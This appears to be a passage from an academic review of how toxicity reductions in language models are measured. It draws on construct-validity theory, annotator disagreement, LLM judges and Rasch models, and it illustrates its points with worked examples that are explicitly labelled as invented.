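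The judges were less accurate about single sentences. In 83% of the combinations, the typical error was more than half a point. Results also depended on the set-up, especially on which model was the judge. A scale from −3 to 3 made judges rate toxicity 0.31 points too high on average, perhaps because they took zero to mean "neutral" rather than the middle of the scale. A constant error like this cancels out when comparing scores before and after an intervention, but not when comparing papers that use different scales.

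LLM judges also produce false positives. In *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026), an LLM judge's labels matched people's for 86.4% of existing texts and 87.6% of 900 new ones, all written by language models. Its most common mistake was labeling harmless text as hate. False positives matter most after a successful intervention, when nearly all the text is harmless, so a judge can have the same problem as the classifier it is meant to check.

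Vaugrante and Hagendorff compared judges with an average person, but people disagree about toxicity. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) examines whose labels three language models matched in four annotation tasks. The annotators' demographic group made little difference. The best predictor was the entropy of the human labels,

*H* = −Σ *pₖ* log *pₖ*,

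where *pₖ* is the share of annotators who chose label *k*. Entropy is zero when everyone agrees and highest when they split evenly. Models agreed with annotators least on the texts that divided the annotators themselves.

Some of this is unavoidable, since a single answer to a text that splits people evenly must contradict half of them. The paper concludes that language models can label such data without much harm to particular groups. But demographics also predict little about people's own ratings, so a judge's ratings could easily match those of one camp without matching those of one demographic group. In the study by Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, attitudes such as racist beliefs were strongly related to ratings of anti-Black posts. A fairer test would compare judges with annotators who hold different attitudes.

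Another option is to tell the judge model whose judgment to predict. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) describes a test in which language models and people estimate what percentage of women, men or non-binary people would find a comment toxic. The correct answers come from separate annotators in each group, whose ratings the estimators never see. The same test would work on continuations that a model wrote before and after an intervention. If the judge's estimates closely matched each group's ratings, researchers could use them to see which readers had benefited.

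## Testing the score with the methods of construct validity

Psychologists wanted to test for disputed qualities such as anxiety and hostility, but had no existing measure good enough to check a new test against. They developed methods for working out what a test measures, called construct validation. Researchers studying detoxification can use these methods to see how much more evidence they need to claim "this intervention reduced toxicity" than "this intervention reduced the classifier's score".

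### What a correlation leaves open

In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), Cronbach and Meehl define a construct as an attribute that we suppose people have and that shows in their test results. They imagine a test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed an exam. If the test is only meant to predict sweating, that correlation is enough evidence. But a psychologist who thinks the test measures proneness to anxiety has to rule out other explanations for the correlation, such as academic ambition. If the scores also correlate at 0.68 with an established anxiety scale and hardly at all with students' career aims, ambition is an unlikely explanation.

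Perspective API's scores predict human ratings of GPT-2's text fairly well, with a correlation of 0.65, but swearing may partly explain both the scores and the ratings.

Cronbach and Meehl argue that a construct gets its meaning from a nomological network, the set of laws that connect it to other things. A network for toxicity might include the claims that insults are toxic and that toxic replies drive some people away. People who accept different networks can draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence. Suppose one psychologist includes repressed hostility in "aggressiveness" and another uses the word to mean open assault. Evidence that convinces the first that a test measures aggressiveness will convince the second that it doesn't. The same can happen with a toxicity score when readers disagree about whether swearing is toxic. Cronbach and Meehl therefore expect researchers to state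 their theory clearly enough for others to reject it, and anyone who rejects it has to validate the test again.

They also discuss coaching pupils for an intelligence test. Higher scores after coaching are evidence for the test if the pupils' thinking at school also improves, and evidence against it if only their test-taking does. An internal intervention on a language model is closely parallel to coaching, and the toxicity score alone can't show whether the intervention made the model less toxic outside the test or only improved its score.

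### From a contested concept to an instrument

A model can predict its target accurately even when the target is a poor measure of the intended concept. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) discusses software that US healthcare providers used to choose patients for extra care. The software estimated each patient's need from the predicted cost of treatment. But Black patients had less access to care, so their past treatment had cost less than that of white patients with similar needs. Only 18% of the patients that one such model selected were Black. More accurate cost predictions would not have solved this problem. Similarly, if annotators' labels differ from the concept of toxicity, predicting those labels more accurately will not correct the difference.

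In *Position*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) divide measurement into four levels: a broad concept, an explicit definition, an instrument and the resulting measurements. The table applies them to detoxification.

| Level | Common practice | A version that is easier to test |
|---|---|---|
| Broad concept | Toxicity | Toxicity |
| Explicit definition | One sentence about rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comments | Text that insults, threatens or demeans a person or group, openly or by implication, with or without swearing |
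| Instrument | A classifier trained on online comments | Trained readers who see the prompt and the continuation, plus a classifier checked against them |
| Measurements | Average score on RealToxicityPrompts | Share of hostile continuations before and after, on a random sample of the intended users' prompts |

In a similar example, Wallach and colleagues define text that demeans social groups by listing patterns, such as comparing a group to an animal or a disease, and then count how often each occurs. Another researcher might notice that the list leaves out slurs, and disabled people might want to add being called "inspirational". Both can object without knowing how a classifier works. But Wallach and colleagues say machine-learning researchers often go straight from the concept to the instrument, which makes their choices hard for anyone else to see or dispute.

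Someone who considers all swearing toxic would write a different definition from the one in the right-hand column. More data would not settle that disagreement, because it is about values. Jacobs and Wallach similarly argue that competing mathematical definitions of fairness come from competing ideas of what is fair.

### Measuring too little and too much

*Validity of Psychological Assessment* (Messick, 1995) describes two main threats to validity, both present to some degree in every assessment. *Construct underrepresentation* means that a test leaves out part of what it should measure, as when a toxicity classifier misses veiled hostility. *Construct-irrelevant variance* means that something the test isn't meant to measure also affects the score, as when a history exam is harder for slow readers. A toxicity classifier has this problem if it gives harmless text a higher score because it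 is written in African American English (AAE).

An intervention can exploit both faults at once. Suppose a classifier's average score is

*S* = 0.5*O* + 0.1*V* + 0.2*D*,

where *O* is the share of continuations that are openly hostile, *V* is the share with only veiled hostility and *D* is the share in AAE. The table shows what happens if an intervention makes half of the open hostility veiled and removes most of the AAE.

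| | Openly hostile | Veiled hostility | In AAE | All hostility | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 20% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 0.15 |
| After | 10% | 20% | 5% | 30% | 0.08 |

The score falls by nearly half, although the model produces hostile text exactly as often as before. Some readers will prefer veiled hostility to open insults, but if a paper reported only the score, they would not know that the model had replaced one with the other.

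Messick admits that it is often hard to say what is irrelevant. Skill in explaining mathematics is irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge, but it is part of the broader ability that some American teachers call "mathematical power". In the same way, whether swearing is relevant depends on whether toxicity means only hostility or also includes bad language. Dialect is a much clearer case, since hardly anyone would defend a definition that makes AAE toxic in itself.

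Messick thinks that how scores respond to experimental treatments is probably more revealing than correlations. Researchers could therefore test a classifier with changes whose effect on toxicity they already know. If they steer a model towards AAE without making it more hostile, the toxicity score should stay the same. If they rewrite open insults as veiled ones, the score should fall only as far as their definition treats veiled insults as less toxic. A classifier that fails these tests is a poor way to judge interventions, even if it agrees well with annotators on ordinary comments.

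### Evidence for and against the claim

*Content* evidence concerns whether an instrument covers the whole definition and nothing else. Researchers could support the claim by listing the main forms of hostility and showing that their classifier recognises each one in the model's output. If the classifier regularly missed one of them, that would count against the claim. The way researchers combine scores also matters. Expected Maximum Toxicity may suit someone who wants to know the worst a model will do, but not someone who wants to know how much toxic text users will see.

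*Convergent* evidence is agreement with other measures of the same construct. Jacobs and Wallach warn that it can give a false sense of security. COMPAS, a program that US courts use to estimate whether defendants will reoffend, counts arrests as crimes. Its scores would probably agree with those of any other program that does the same, even though some arrests are mistaken and some crimes lead to no arrest. Hartmann and colleagues find a similar problem in toxicity research. Researchers used Perspective API's scores as training labels for detoxification methods such as DExperts, then used Perspective API to score the results. Agreement with readers' own judgments of the output would be much stronger evidence.

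A test also needs *discriminant* evidence, which shows that it does not agree too closely with measures of other things. A social-intelligence test failed on this point in the 1930s. Three of its parts correlated with one another at 0.23 to 0.31, but with parts of a mental-alertness test at 0.29 to 0.48. A toxicity score has the same weakness if its changes follow the loss of swearing more closely than the loss of hostility. Some correlation with swearing is still expected, because hostile people often swear.

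*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) describes a version of this test for cases with only one score. Researchers check whether the score predicts outcomes related to the intended construct better than outcomes related to a different construct. For toxicity, they could test whether it predicts readers' complaints about contempt better than complaints about bad language. But there is no principled threshold for how large the difference should be.

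*Predictive* evidence concerns events outside the measurement. Jacobs and Wallach distinguish it from accuracy on held-out data, which for a toxicity classifier only shows that it can reproduce more labels of the same kind. Perspective API defines toxicity partly by whether a comment is likely to make people leave a discussion, so a better test would be to have volunteers join discussions containing text from either the original or the altered model and count how many leave early. Fewer departures with the altered model's text would support the claim that it is less toxic under that definition. No difference would weaken the claim, although some people stay in a discussion to argue.

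*Consequences* are the most disputed kind of evidence. Messick counts a harmful consequence against a test's validity only if it comes from one of his two threats. If AAE speakers get worse answers because the score rewarded the loss of their dialect, the measurement is at fault. If a model that insults people less also writes duller satire, the score may be correct, and whether to accept the trade-off is a policy question. Wallach and colleagues give a harder example, in which suppressing demeaning text also censors advice for members of a group who want to write about their own experiences.

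Researchers who build tests for language models often provide little of this evidence. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, and nearly half of those definitions were of contested concepts. Only 53% offered any evidence of construct validity, even counting quite weak evidence, such as authors' suggestions that their design better captured what users want. Just 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. These percentages are approximate because reviewers who read the same paper agreed only moderately. The review covers language-model benchmarks in general rather than detoxification experiments, but its recommendation to measure the components of a concept separately applies directly to them.

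### Several qualities, several methods

Psychologists have a standard design for collecting convergent and discriminant evidence together. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, observed that every score reflects both the quality of interest and the method of measuring it. In an early study they cite, schoolchildren rated their classmates, and the ratings for courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74. But the ratings for courtesy correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The high correlation between courtesy and honesty therefore probably arose mostly because children rated the same classmates well or badly on everything, not because polite children are honest.

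Campbell and Fiske propose measuring several qualities, each by several methods, and correlating all the results. Measures of the same quality by different methods should correlate clearly. They should also correlate more highly than measures of different qualities do, even when those share a method. The correlations among the qualities should follow a similar pattern whichever method researchers use.

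To adapt the design to an intervention, researchers can measure changes instead of levels. They would measure toxicity, swearing, AAE and mentions of identity in the output of the original and the altered model, using a classifier, an LLM judge and people for each. The claim that toxicity fell passes the test with these invented figures, which are shares of continuations:

| Invented figures: the claim passes | Classifier | LLM judge | People |
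|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 20% → 8% | 22% → 10% | 19% → 9% |
| Contains swearing | 25% → 20% | 26% → 20% | 24% → 19% |
| In AAE | 15% → 15% | 14% → 14% | 15% → 14% |
| Mentions an identity | 12% → 12% | 12% → 11% | 13% → 12% |

All three methods show toxicity falling by about half, while AAE and mentions of identity hardly change. Swearing falls a little, but if half of the toxic continuations contained swearwords, removing 10 to 12 percentage points of toxic text would also remove 5 or 6 points of swearing.

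The claim fails with these figures:

| Invented figures: the claim fails | Classifier | LLM judge | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 20% → 8% | 22% → 17% | 19% → 18% |
| Contains swearing | 25% → 6% | 26% → 7% | 24% → 6% |
| In AAE | 15% → 6% | 14% → 7% | 15% → 7% |
| Mentions an identity | 12% → 5% | 12% → 5% | 13% → 6% |

People find almost as much toxicity as before, although the model swears far less, uses less AAE and mentions identities less often. The classifier's toxicity figure is the same in both tables, so a paper that reported only this figure would make the two interventions look equally successful.

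Averages can't show whether the classifier's scores and people's ratings changed on the same prompts, so researchers should also correlate the changes across prompts. Suppose changes in the classifier's toxicity score correlate at 0.55 with changes in people's toxicity ratings and at 0.25 with changes in their ratings of swearing. The first correlation is higher, as Campbell and Fiske's rules require. If the correlations were 0.15 and 0.60, the classifier's score would mostly reflect the loss of swearing.

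These correlations need a lot of data because changes are noisier than levels. If the measurements before and after have equal variance and the same reliability *r*, and correlate with each other at ρ, the reliability of the change is

(*r* − ρ) / (1 − ρ).

With *r* = 0.8 and ρ = 0.6, this is only 0.5. Averaging over more continuations per prompt raises *r* but gives people more text to read.

The methods should also be as independent as possible. Campbell and Fiske treat independence as a matter of degree, and a classifier and an LLM judge may share some biases. Human ratings are therefore the most important method, at least for toxicity. For AAE, the raters should include speakers of the dialect.

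Suau and colleagues filled in part of such a grid for AurA, using a classifier, a lexicon of hurtful words and human comparisons, but they did not measure AAE or mentions of identity. *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations* (2024) showed that the design is usable in a related field by applying it to measures of how understandable and accurate explanations of a model are. More elaborate statistical versions have been harder to use. *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* attributes this partly to calculations that fail to reach a solution and to disagreement about which model to fit.

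### Does the score mean the same thing before and after?

Comparing two groups' scores assumes *measurement invariance*, which means that equally toxic texts get the same score on average in both groups. A classifier violates this assumption if it scores harmless African American English (AAE) higher than harmless standard English. If one model writes more AAE than another, we can't use that classifier's scores to compare their toxicity.

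Invariance also has to hold between the original model and the altered one. Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, notes that researchers may need to establish it before they interpret differences between models, or between versions of the same model. An intervention creates a new version. If *h* is the share of continuations that are toxic, *a* is the average score of harmless text and *c* is the average score of toxic text, the overall average is

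*S* = (1 − *h*)*a* + *hc*.

Researchers usually attribute a fall in *S* to a fall in *h*, which is safe only if *a* and *c* stay the same. In this invented example they don't:

| | Toxic share (*h*) | Harmless text scores (*a*) | Toxic text scores (*c*) | Average score (*S*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 20% | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.26 |
| After | 20% | 0.08 | 0.55 | 0.17 |

The average falls by a third, although a fifth of the text is toxic in both cases. The scores might be lower because the harmless text contains less AAE or friendly swearing, or because the insults in the toxic text have become more polite.

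Validating a classifier on forum comments can't rule this out. It gives one estimate of *a* and one of *c*, both for text that people wrote. Even perfect estimates wouldn't show whether an intervention changes the values in a model's output. Checking the classifier on the original model's output, as Gehman and colleagues did for GPT-2, gives only the values in the "before" row. An intervention is especially likely to change *a* and *c* if researchers located toxicity with the same kind of labels used to train the classifier.

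To test invariance directly, researchers could have people rate continuations from both models, in random order and without knowing which model wrote them. The researchers would then compare the classifier's scores for the two models on texts that people rated alike. For harmless text, this comparison needs fairly few examples. If scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, 200 harmless texts from each model give a standard error of only 0.02 for the difference in mean scores, so the gap between 0.15 and 0.08 would be easy to detect. The comparison is harder for toxic text because a successful intervention leaves so little of it.

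The correlation between scores and ratings is a less reliable guide to invariance. In Welbl and colleagues' experiment, the correlation fell after strong filtering. The classifier may have become less accurate on the new text, but a correlation also shrinks when nearly all the texts are harmless, because there is less variation to predict.

### Putting a number on validity

Cronbach and Meehl wanted researchers to estimate how valid a test is instead of declaring it valid. They imagine a creativity test that correlates at 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge. If creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, at least 16% of the variation in scores (0.40²) is irrelevant to creativity. If the test also correlates at 0.60 with a task that requires creativity, they tentatively estimate that creativity accounts for at least 36% of the variation (0.60²). The true share would then lie between 36%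 and 84%.

The same method gives a rough range for Perspective API. Its correlation of 0.65 with human ratings of GPT-2's text suggests that at least 42% of the variation in its scores reflects toxicity. In one collection of tweets, its scores had a correlation of 0.45 with AAE. If AAE and toxicity were unrelated there, about 20% of the variation was irrelevant, so at most 80% could reflect toxicity. The two figures come from different kinds of text, and the raters may have reacted to some of the same irrelevant features as the classifier, so the range is only an illustration.

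Even a precise figure of this kind would not show that an intervention reduced toxicity. If toxicity explained 80% of the differences in score between texts, an intervention could still lower the score entirely by changing whatever explains the other 20%, for example by removing AAE.

Schimmack writes in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few psychologists follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice to quantify validity, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, tries to quantify it for tests of language models' abilities. Social scientists usually look for a few underlying abilities that explain many test scores. Applied to language models, this method often finds a main "ability" that just reflects the model's size. Computer scientists predict scores from size but ignore measurement error.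 Kearns combines the two approaches in a statistical model where size affects abilities, and abilities affect scores with some error. On results from a public leaderboard, this model fitted the data better than the social scientists' method and predicted scores on unseen tests better than the computer scientists' method.

In a detoxification experiment, the strength of the intervention could cause the same confusion as size. Strong steering can lower toxicity, swearing, AAE and fluency together. A researcher using a simple statistical analysis might find one factor behind all of these changes and label it "toxicity", when it was the strength of the steering. Kearns's approach could help separate toxicity from steering strength, but it would need results from many models, strengths and instruments, far more than a typical experiment provides. Even then, no statistical model can show that a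 factor deserves the name "toxicity", because that depends on how toxicity is defined.

### Can anyone measure a contested quality?

Messick treats validity as a property of a score's interpretation rather than of the test. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The concept of validity*, consider a test valid only if the attribute it is meant to measure exists and differences in that attribute cause differences in the score. Hood (2009), in *Validity in Psychological Testing and Scientific Realism*, relates this disagreement to a wider philosophical dispute over whether scientific theories describe things that really exist.

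A thermometer meets Borsboom and colleagues' conditions because heat makes the mercury expand. It is more doubtful whether a toxicity score meets them. Hartmann and colleagues argue that Jigsaw's definition treats something that depends on the reader as if it were a property of the text. A classifier cannot validly measure toxicity if there is no single quality by that name.

One reply is that "toxic to Ruth" can be real even if "toxic" without a reader is not. A remark may have a stable tendency to offend Ruth, and that tendency can cause her to rate it as toxic. The share of a population that would object is also a real quantity. But future readers' objections can't cause the classifier's score, because the text causes both. On a strict reading of Borsboom and colleagues, who require the measured attribute to cause the score, a toxicity classifier therefore predicts people's reactions but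 does not measure them. Readers' own ratings come closer to meeting this requirement.

A toxicity classifier is unlikely to replace people's judgment as the standard for toxicity, even though thermometers replaced people's sense of hot and cold as the standard for temperature. Cronbach and Meehl point out that scientists first judged thermometers by whether they agreed with that sense. Thermometers later became the standard because they gave more consistent results and physicists developed a theory that explained them. A classifier can also be more consistent than people, but no comparable theory of toxicity exists, and people's reactions are part of most definitions of the word.

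Those who follow Messick can avoid the question of whether the attribute exists by validating a particular use of the score. A company might want to know which of two steering strengths will draw fewer customer complaints. If the classifier's scores reliably predict complaints about text from both versions of the model, they are valid enough for that decision. This standard is workable and suits a contested quality better than a search for a single true attribute. But evidence for this use would not support the general claim that toxicity fell, because other readers may object to different things.

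Borsboom and colleagues' emphasis on causes is still useful, because a score can predict complaints for the wrong reason and stop predicting them once an intervention changes the text. In *From Prompts to Constructs*, Lin (2027) applies their conditions to psychological tests of language models. When a model agrees with "I worry about the future", we don't know whether it has any anxiety for the answer to reflect. Detoxification researchers have an easier task, because they can study whether a text is hostile to its readers without deciding whether the model feels hostility.

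Researchers can also test the causal condition directly. They could write each remark in four versions: friendly and hostile, each with and without a swearword. Several groups of readers would confirm which versions are hostile. If the score depends mainly on the swearword rather than on hostility, Borsboom and colleagues would have to reject it as a measure of hostility, and Messick would call the swearword's effect construct-irrelevant variance.

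## Measuring the change without averaging annotators

Perspectivism is the view that researchers should keep disagreement among annotators as information instead of averaging it away. Kellert, Kondury and colleagues distinguish a weak and a strong form in *Structured Disagreement in Health-Literacy Annotation* (2026). In the weak form, researchers keep every annotator's label in the data. In the strong form, they also use the disagreement to train and evaluate models and to explain the models' results.

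In a detoxification experiment, the weak form would mean publishing each person's rating of each output, before and after the intervention, with a code showing which ratings came from the same person. Readers who distrust the average could then calculate their own and find disagreements that a single label hides. *Polarized Opinion Detection Improves the Detection of Toxic Language* (Pavlopoulos and Likas, 2024) gives the example of a post that 49% of annotators rate 5 (very toxic) and the rest rate 1 (clearly civil), which a majority vote would label "civil".

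Pavlopoulos and Likas also measure how far ratings split into camps. They start at the most common rating, move outwards, and find the largest rise in the share of annotators from one rating to the next. They divide that rise by the share who gave the most common rating. If opinions gather around one rating, there is no rise and the result is 0. In the example, the share jumps from 0 at a rating of 4 to 0.49 at a rating of 5, so the result is 0.49 / 0.51, or 0.96. This measure correlated at 0.90 with the judgments of sixty researchers who study polarisation. With few annotators, however, one careless answer can look like a second camp. For example, four ratings of 1 and a single 5 give 0.25.

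Researchers who adopt the strong form would measure the intervention's effect separately for people who disagree about toxicity. They might ask those people for ratings directly or train a model to predict them.

### One intervention, two results

Suppose researchers collect 100 outputs from a model before an intervention and 100 afterwards. The classifier flags swearing and insults, and so do readers in group A. Readers in group B don't mind friendly swearing but object to insults and veiled prejudice. All the figures are invented.

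| Kind of output | Before | After | Who objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly swearing | 20 | 4 | Classifier, group A |
| Insults | 10 | 3 | Classifier, group A, group B |
| Veiled prejudice | 10 | 13 | Group B |
| Neutral | 60 | 80 | Nobody |

Adding up the outputs that each of them objects to gives very different results:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 30 | 7 | −77% |
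| Group A | 30 | 7 | −77% |
| Group B | 20 | 16 | −20% |
| Average of the two groups | 25 | 11.5 | −54% |

Group A sees toxicity fall by much more than 54%, and group B sees it fall by much less. A reader who minded only veiled prejudice would see toxicity rise by 30%.

The average also depends on whom the researchers recruit. If group B makes up a share *b* of the panel, panel members object on average to 30 − 10*b* outputs before the intervention and 7 + 9*b* afterwards. Toxicity falls by 73% if one member in ten belongs to group B, and by 28% if nine in ten do. Even with accurate data, a paper that gave only the panel's average could report a reduction anywhere from 20% to 77%.

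Researchers who don't know which groups exist can still sort the outputs by whether annotators agree. The number of outputs that everyone calls toxic falls from 10 to 3, and the number that divide the panel falls from 30 to 17. The drop from 10 to 3 is the safest claim to make about this intervention, because both groups would accept it.

Kellert and colleagues show why such a breakdown can matter, although their subject is health. Four annotators graded answers that people in Ecuador and Peru had given to questions about COVID-19. City dwellers scored higher than rural people overall, but rural people scored higher on questions where the annotators agreed only moderately. Kellert and colleagues conclude that valid inference requires strong perspectivism. But sorting questions by agreement also sorts them by subject, and their main analysis used only seven questions, so the reversal may have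 more to do with the questions' subjects than with how much the annotators agreed.

Separate results need larger samples. If researchers collect 300 outputs from each version of the model, the standard error of group B's four-point drop is

√(0.20 × 0.80 / 300 + 0.16 × 0.84 / 300) ≈ 0.031,

or 3.1 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval runs from a drop of about 10 points to a rise of about 2, so the experiment can't establish that group B sees any improvement. Group A's drop of 23 points has almost the same standard error and is beyond doubt. To have an 80% chance of detecting group B's drop, the researchers would need about 1,450 outputs per version. Giving both versions the same prompts would help somewhat, because some prompts lead to toxic text from either one.

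With 300 outputs, the effect for group B is unknown. Reporting "no significant change for group B" might lead readers to think that the intervention had failed for that group, which the data don't show.

### Separating slips from opinions

The example assumes that people always give their true opinion, but they sometimes misread texts, click the wrong button or change their minds. *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) introduced a way to remove these errors and inconsistencies while keeping the disagreement between people. The method compares a classifier's predictions with each person's *primary label*, the answer that person would give most often if they judged the same text many times without remembering earlier answers.

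They first estimate how often people depart from their primary label. If the chance of a slip is *p*, two answers by the same person to a yes-or-no question differ when exactly one of them is a slip. The rate of self-contradiction is therefore

*r* = 2*p*(1 − *p*), which gives *p* = (1 − √(1 − 2*r*)) / 2.

Some of Jigsaw's annotators rated the same comment more than once, which produced 100,696 repeated ratings. On comments that 55% to 60% of annotators called toxic, people contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time, so *p* is about 0.18. Gordon, Zhou and colleagues calculate a separate *p* for each level of agreement, because people contradict themselves more often on borderline comments.

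They then correct the share of "toxic" labels. If a share *s* of the answers are "toxic", the share of people whose primary label is "toxic" is

(*s* − *p*) / (1 − 2*p*).

For a comment that six out of ten annotators called toxic, this comes to about 65%. The paper's worked example gives nearly the same ratio, with 54% toxic, 28% non-toxic, and the remaining 18% set aside as slips. The correction increases the majority's share because the majority's slips add more to the minority's share than the minority's slips take from it.

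Finally, they draw ten labels per comment from the corrected shares and compare the classifier's output with each one. A classifier that labels this comment toxic is right for about 65% of people and wrong for the other 35%.

The effect on published results is large. Models on Jigsaw's task had reached an AUROC of 0.95, which looks close to perfect. An imaginary classifier that always predicts the majority's answer would score 1.0 against ordinary labels but only 0.73 against people's primary labels. A real classifier from Jigsaw's competition fell from 0.97 to 0.73. Annotators' slips explain little of the drop. Without any correction for them, the imaginary classifier would score 0.70, only 0.03 lower.

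The figure of 0.73 is approximate. Gordon, Zhou and colleagues got 0.81 when they estimated slips with a different method, which needs no repeated ratings. The imaginary classifier also answers only "yes" or "no". One that predicted the share of people who object could rank comments more finely and would probably score higher. Gordon, Zhou and colleagues defend the yes-or-no answer by arguing that a platform has to either remove a comment or leave it up. Their correction also moved the AUROC only 35.5% of the way towards the value based on people's most frequent answers, when tested on 577 comments that somebody had rated at least three times.

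Having some people rate a few outputs twice would mainly help researchers estimate the size of the change an intervention makes. Suppose the members of group B object to 20% of outputs before the intervention and 16% afterwards, but slip 10% of the time in either direction. They would appear to object to 26% and 22.8%, so a 20% reduction would look like 12%. Researchers could use the repeated ratings to estimate the slip rate and recover the true figures. This correction assumes that slips are equally likely in both directions. It also treats every self-contradiction as a slip, although some people may be torn about a text and would accept either answer.

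Removing slips doesn't show which annotators disagree. The method would still give a 54% drop in toxicity for a panel drawn equally from groups A and B.

### Choosing the panel

A related method lets users choose whose opinions count. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) trained a model to predict how each annotator would rate a new text, much as a film service predicts what each customer will enjoy. They used the ratings from the survey by Kumar and colleagues.

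The model combines a numerical summary of the text with learned summaries of the annotator and of the groups the annotator belongs to. The user specifies a panel, for example six women and six men with a certain mix of political views. The system draws 100 such panels, predicts each member's rating from 0 to 4, and averages the ratings within each panel. It returns the median of the 100 averages and shows how often the panels disagreed.

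On comments outside its training data, the model's predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.61 points on average. An ordinary classifier, which predicts the same rating for everybody, was off by 0.90. The improvement was greatest for Black annotators, for whom the average error fell from 1.12 to 0.65. When the model used only annotators' demographic groups, its error was 0.81. Most of the improvement therefore came from information about individuals, as we would expect if demographics predict little about anyone's judgment.

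Gordon, Patel and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to design panels and analysed 16 of the designs. The share of non-white members was 2.9 times as high in the panels as among the survey's annotators, and about 14% of the panels' decisions differed from an ordinary classifier's. Annotators disagreed in 46% of pairs of ratings for the comments whose verdicts changed, and in 37% for the rest. The researchers didn't compare these panels with one that mirrored the survey, so some of the 14% may come from using a more accurate model rather than from choosing different people.

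The same system could rate a language model's output before and after an intervention. The predicted change for each of thousands of annotators would show whether most of them saw a similar improvement or whether the average combined two groups that saw different changes. Researchers could also look for the panel at which their main claim stops being true. In the invented example, a panel with six members from each group finds that toxicity fell by 54%. If one member of group A is replaced with one from group B, the reduction is 49%, so changing one of the twelve members is enough to make the claim that the intervention "more than halved toxicity" false.

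Gordon, Patel and colleagues also let the panel vary with the subject, so that more women judge a comment about women. This makes sense for moderation, but it complicates comparing a model before and after an intervention. If the intervention makes the model write less about women, fewer women will judge the later outputs, and that alone may change the score. Using the same panel for both versions would avoid the problem.

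A predicted rating is still a classifier's output. The classifier was trained on online comments, and an intervention may produce text that it rates less accurately. Its average error of 0.61 points wouldn't matter if the errors cancelled out, but if it regularly underrated veiled prejudice, its ratings would overstate the improvement that group B's members would see.

### Correcting for strict annotators

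A third method comes from educational testing, where some examiners mark more harshly than others. Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020) used it in *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* to build the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, which contains 50,070 comments. The 11,143 annotators answered ten questions about each comment they judged, ranging from whether it was respectful to whether it called for genocide.

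A faceted Rasch model explains each answer by a sum of separate influences:

log(*P*ₖ / *P*ₖ₋₁) = θₙ − δᵢ − αⱼ − τₖ.

*P*ₖ is the probability that annotator *j* gives answer *k* to question *i* about comment *n*, and *P*ₖ₋₁ is the probability of the next milder answer. θₙ is how hateful the comment is. δᵢ is how extreme a comment must be before people say "yes" to question *i*, so it is high for the question about genocide. τₖ is the extra step needed to reach answer *k*. The annotator's own term, αⱼ, is called severity, but the name is misleading because annotators with a higher αⱼ are slower to call a comment hateful (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026, *Rating the Raters*).

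For a single yes-or-no question, we can set δᵢ and τₖ to zero, so the log-odds of "yes" are θ − α. If θ is 0, an annotator with an α of −1 says "yes" 73% of the time and one with an α of 1 says it 27% of the time. Suppose annotators of the first kind happen to label the outputs from before an intervention, and annotators of the second kind label the outputs from after it. The share labelled toxic would fall by 63% even if every output was as hateful as before. In a Rasch model, the annotators' α values account for this difference, and the estimated hatefulness stays the same.

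This works only if the model can compare annotators who rated different texts. Kennedy and colleagues therefore gave each annotator 26 comments, with six from a shared reference set and the others arranged in overlapping batches. They estimated the reliability of both the comments' scores and the annotators' severities at 94%. Unlike ordinary toxicity scores, the resulting scale is designed to measure how bad a comment is instead of how many people object to it.

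The method requires each annotator to apply the questions consistently, but it doesn't require annotators to agree with one another. Two people with very different severities should often give different answers to the same question.

A Rasch model of this kind can handle threshold disagreement, where people draw the line at different points, but not ranking disagreement. For any annotator, the difference in log-odds between two comments is

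(θ₁ − α) − (θ₂ − α) = θ₁ − θ₂.

An annotator's severity cancels out when two comments are compared, so the model assumes that if one annotator is more likely to object to the first comment than to the second, every annotator is.

Groups A and B don't fit that assumption. On a panel with equal numbers from each, group A objects to friendly swearing and group B to veiled prejudice, so the model gives the two kinds of output about the same θ. An intervention that replaced every friendly swearword with a veiled prejudiced remark would appear to have no effect, even though group A would strongly approve of it and group B would strongly object.

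Both groups would keep giving answers that were unlikely under the model, and this poor fit would be a warning. Sachdeva and Boudol explain that researchers in the Rasch tradition treat poor fit as evidence about the questions, the annotators or the concept, and don't adjust the model to remove it. Here, that evidence would suggest measuring swearing and contempt on separate scales. But poor fit can also be mistaken for carelessness. Kennedy and colleagues used fit statistics, among other signs, to remove annotators who seemed to have given poor-quality labels. That is a sensible way to exclude people who click at random, but it could also exclude people who consistently rank texts differently from the majority.

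Researchers can instead let severity vary with the kind of text by adding a term βⱼₘ for annotator *j* and text of type *m*. The model can then represent an annotator who is strict about swearing and lenient about prejudice. *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory* (Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) found that annotators were more likely to see elements of hate speech in comments aimed at their own racial group, a pattern that a single severity for each annotator can't express.

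Language models used as judges also have perspectives of this kind. Sachdeva and Boudol had nine of them answer the corpus's ten questions and placed their answers on the scale derived from human ratings. All nine were more likely than the median person to rate comments as hateful. For comments targeting Muslims, all nine were more likely to do so than their general severity predicted, and for comments targeting gay people, most were less likely. An LLM judge's ratings could therefore change partly because an intervention changed which groups a model wrote about.

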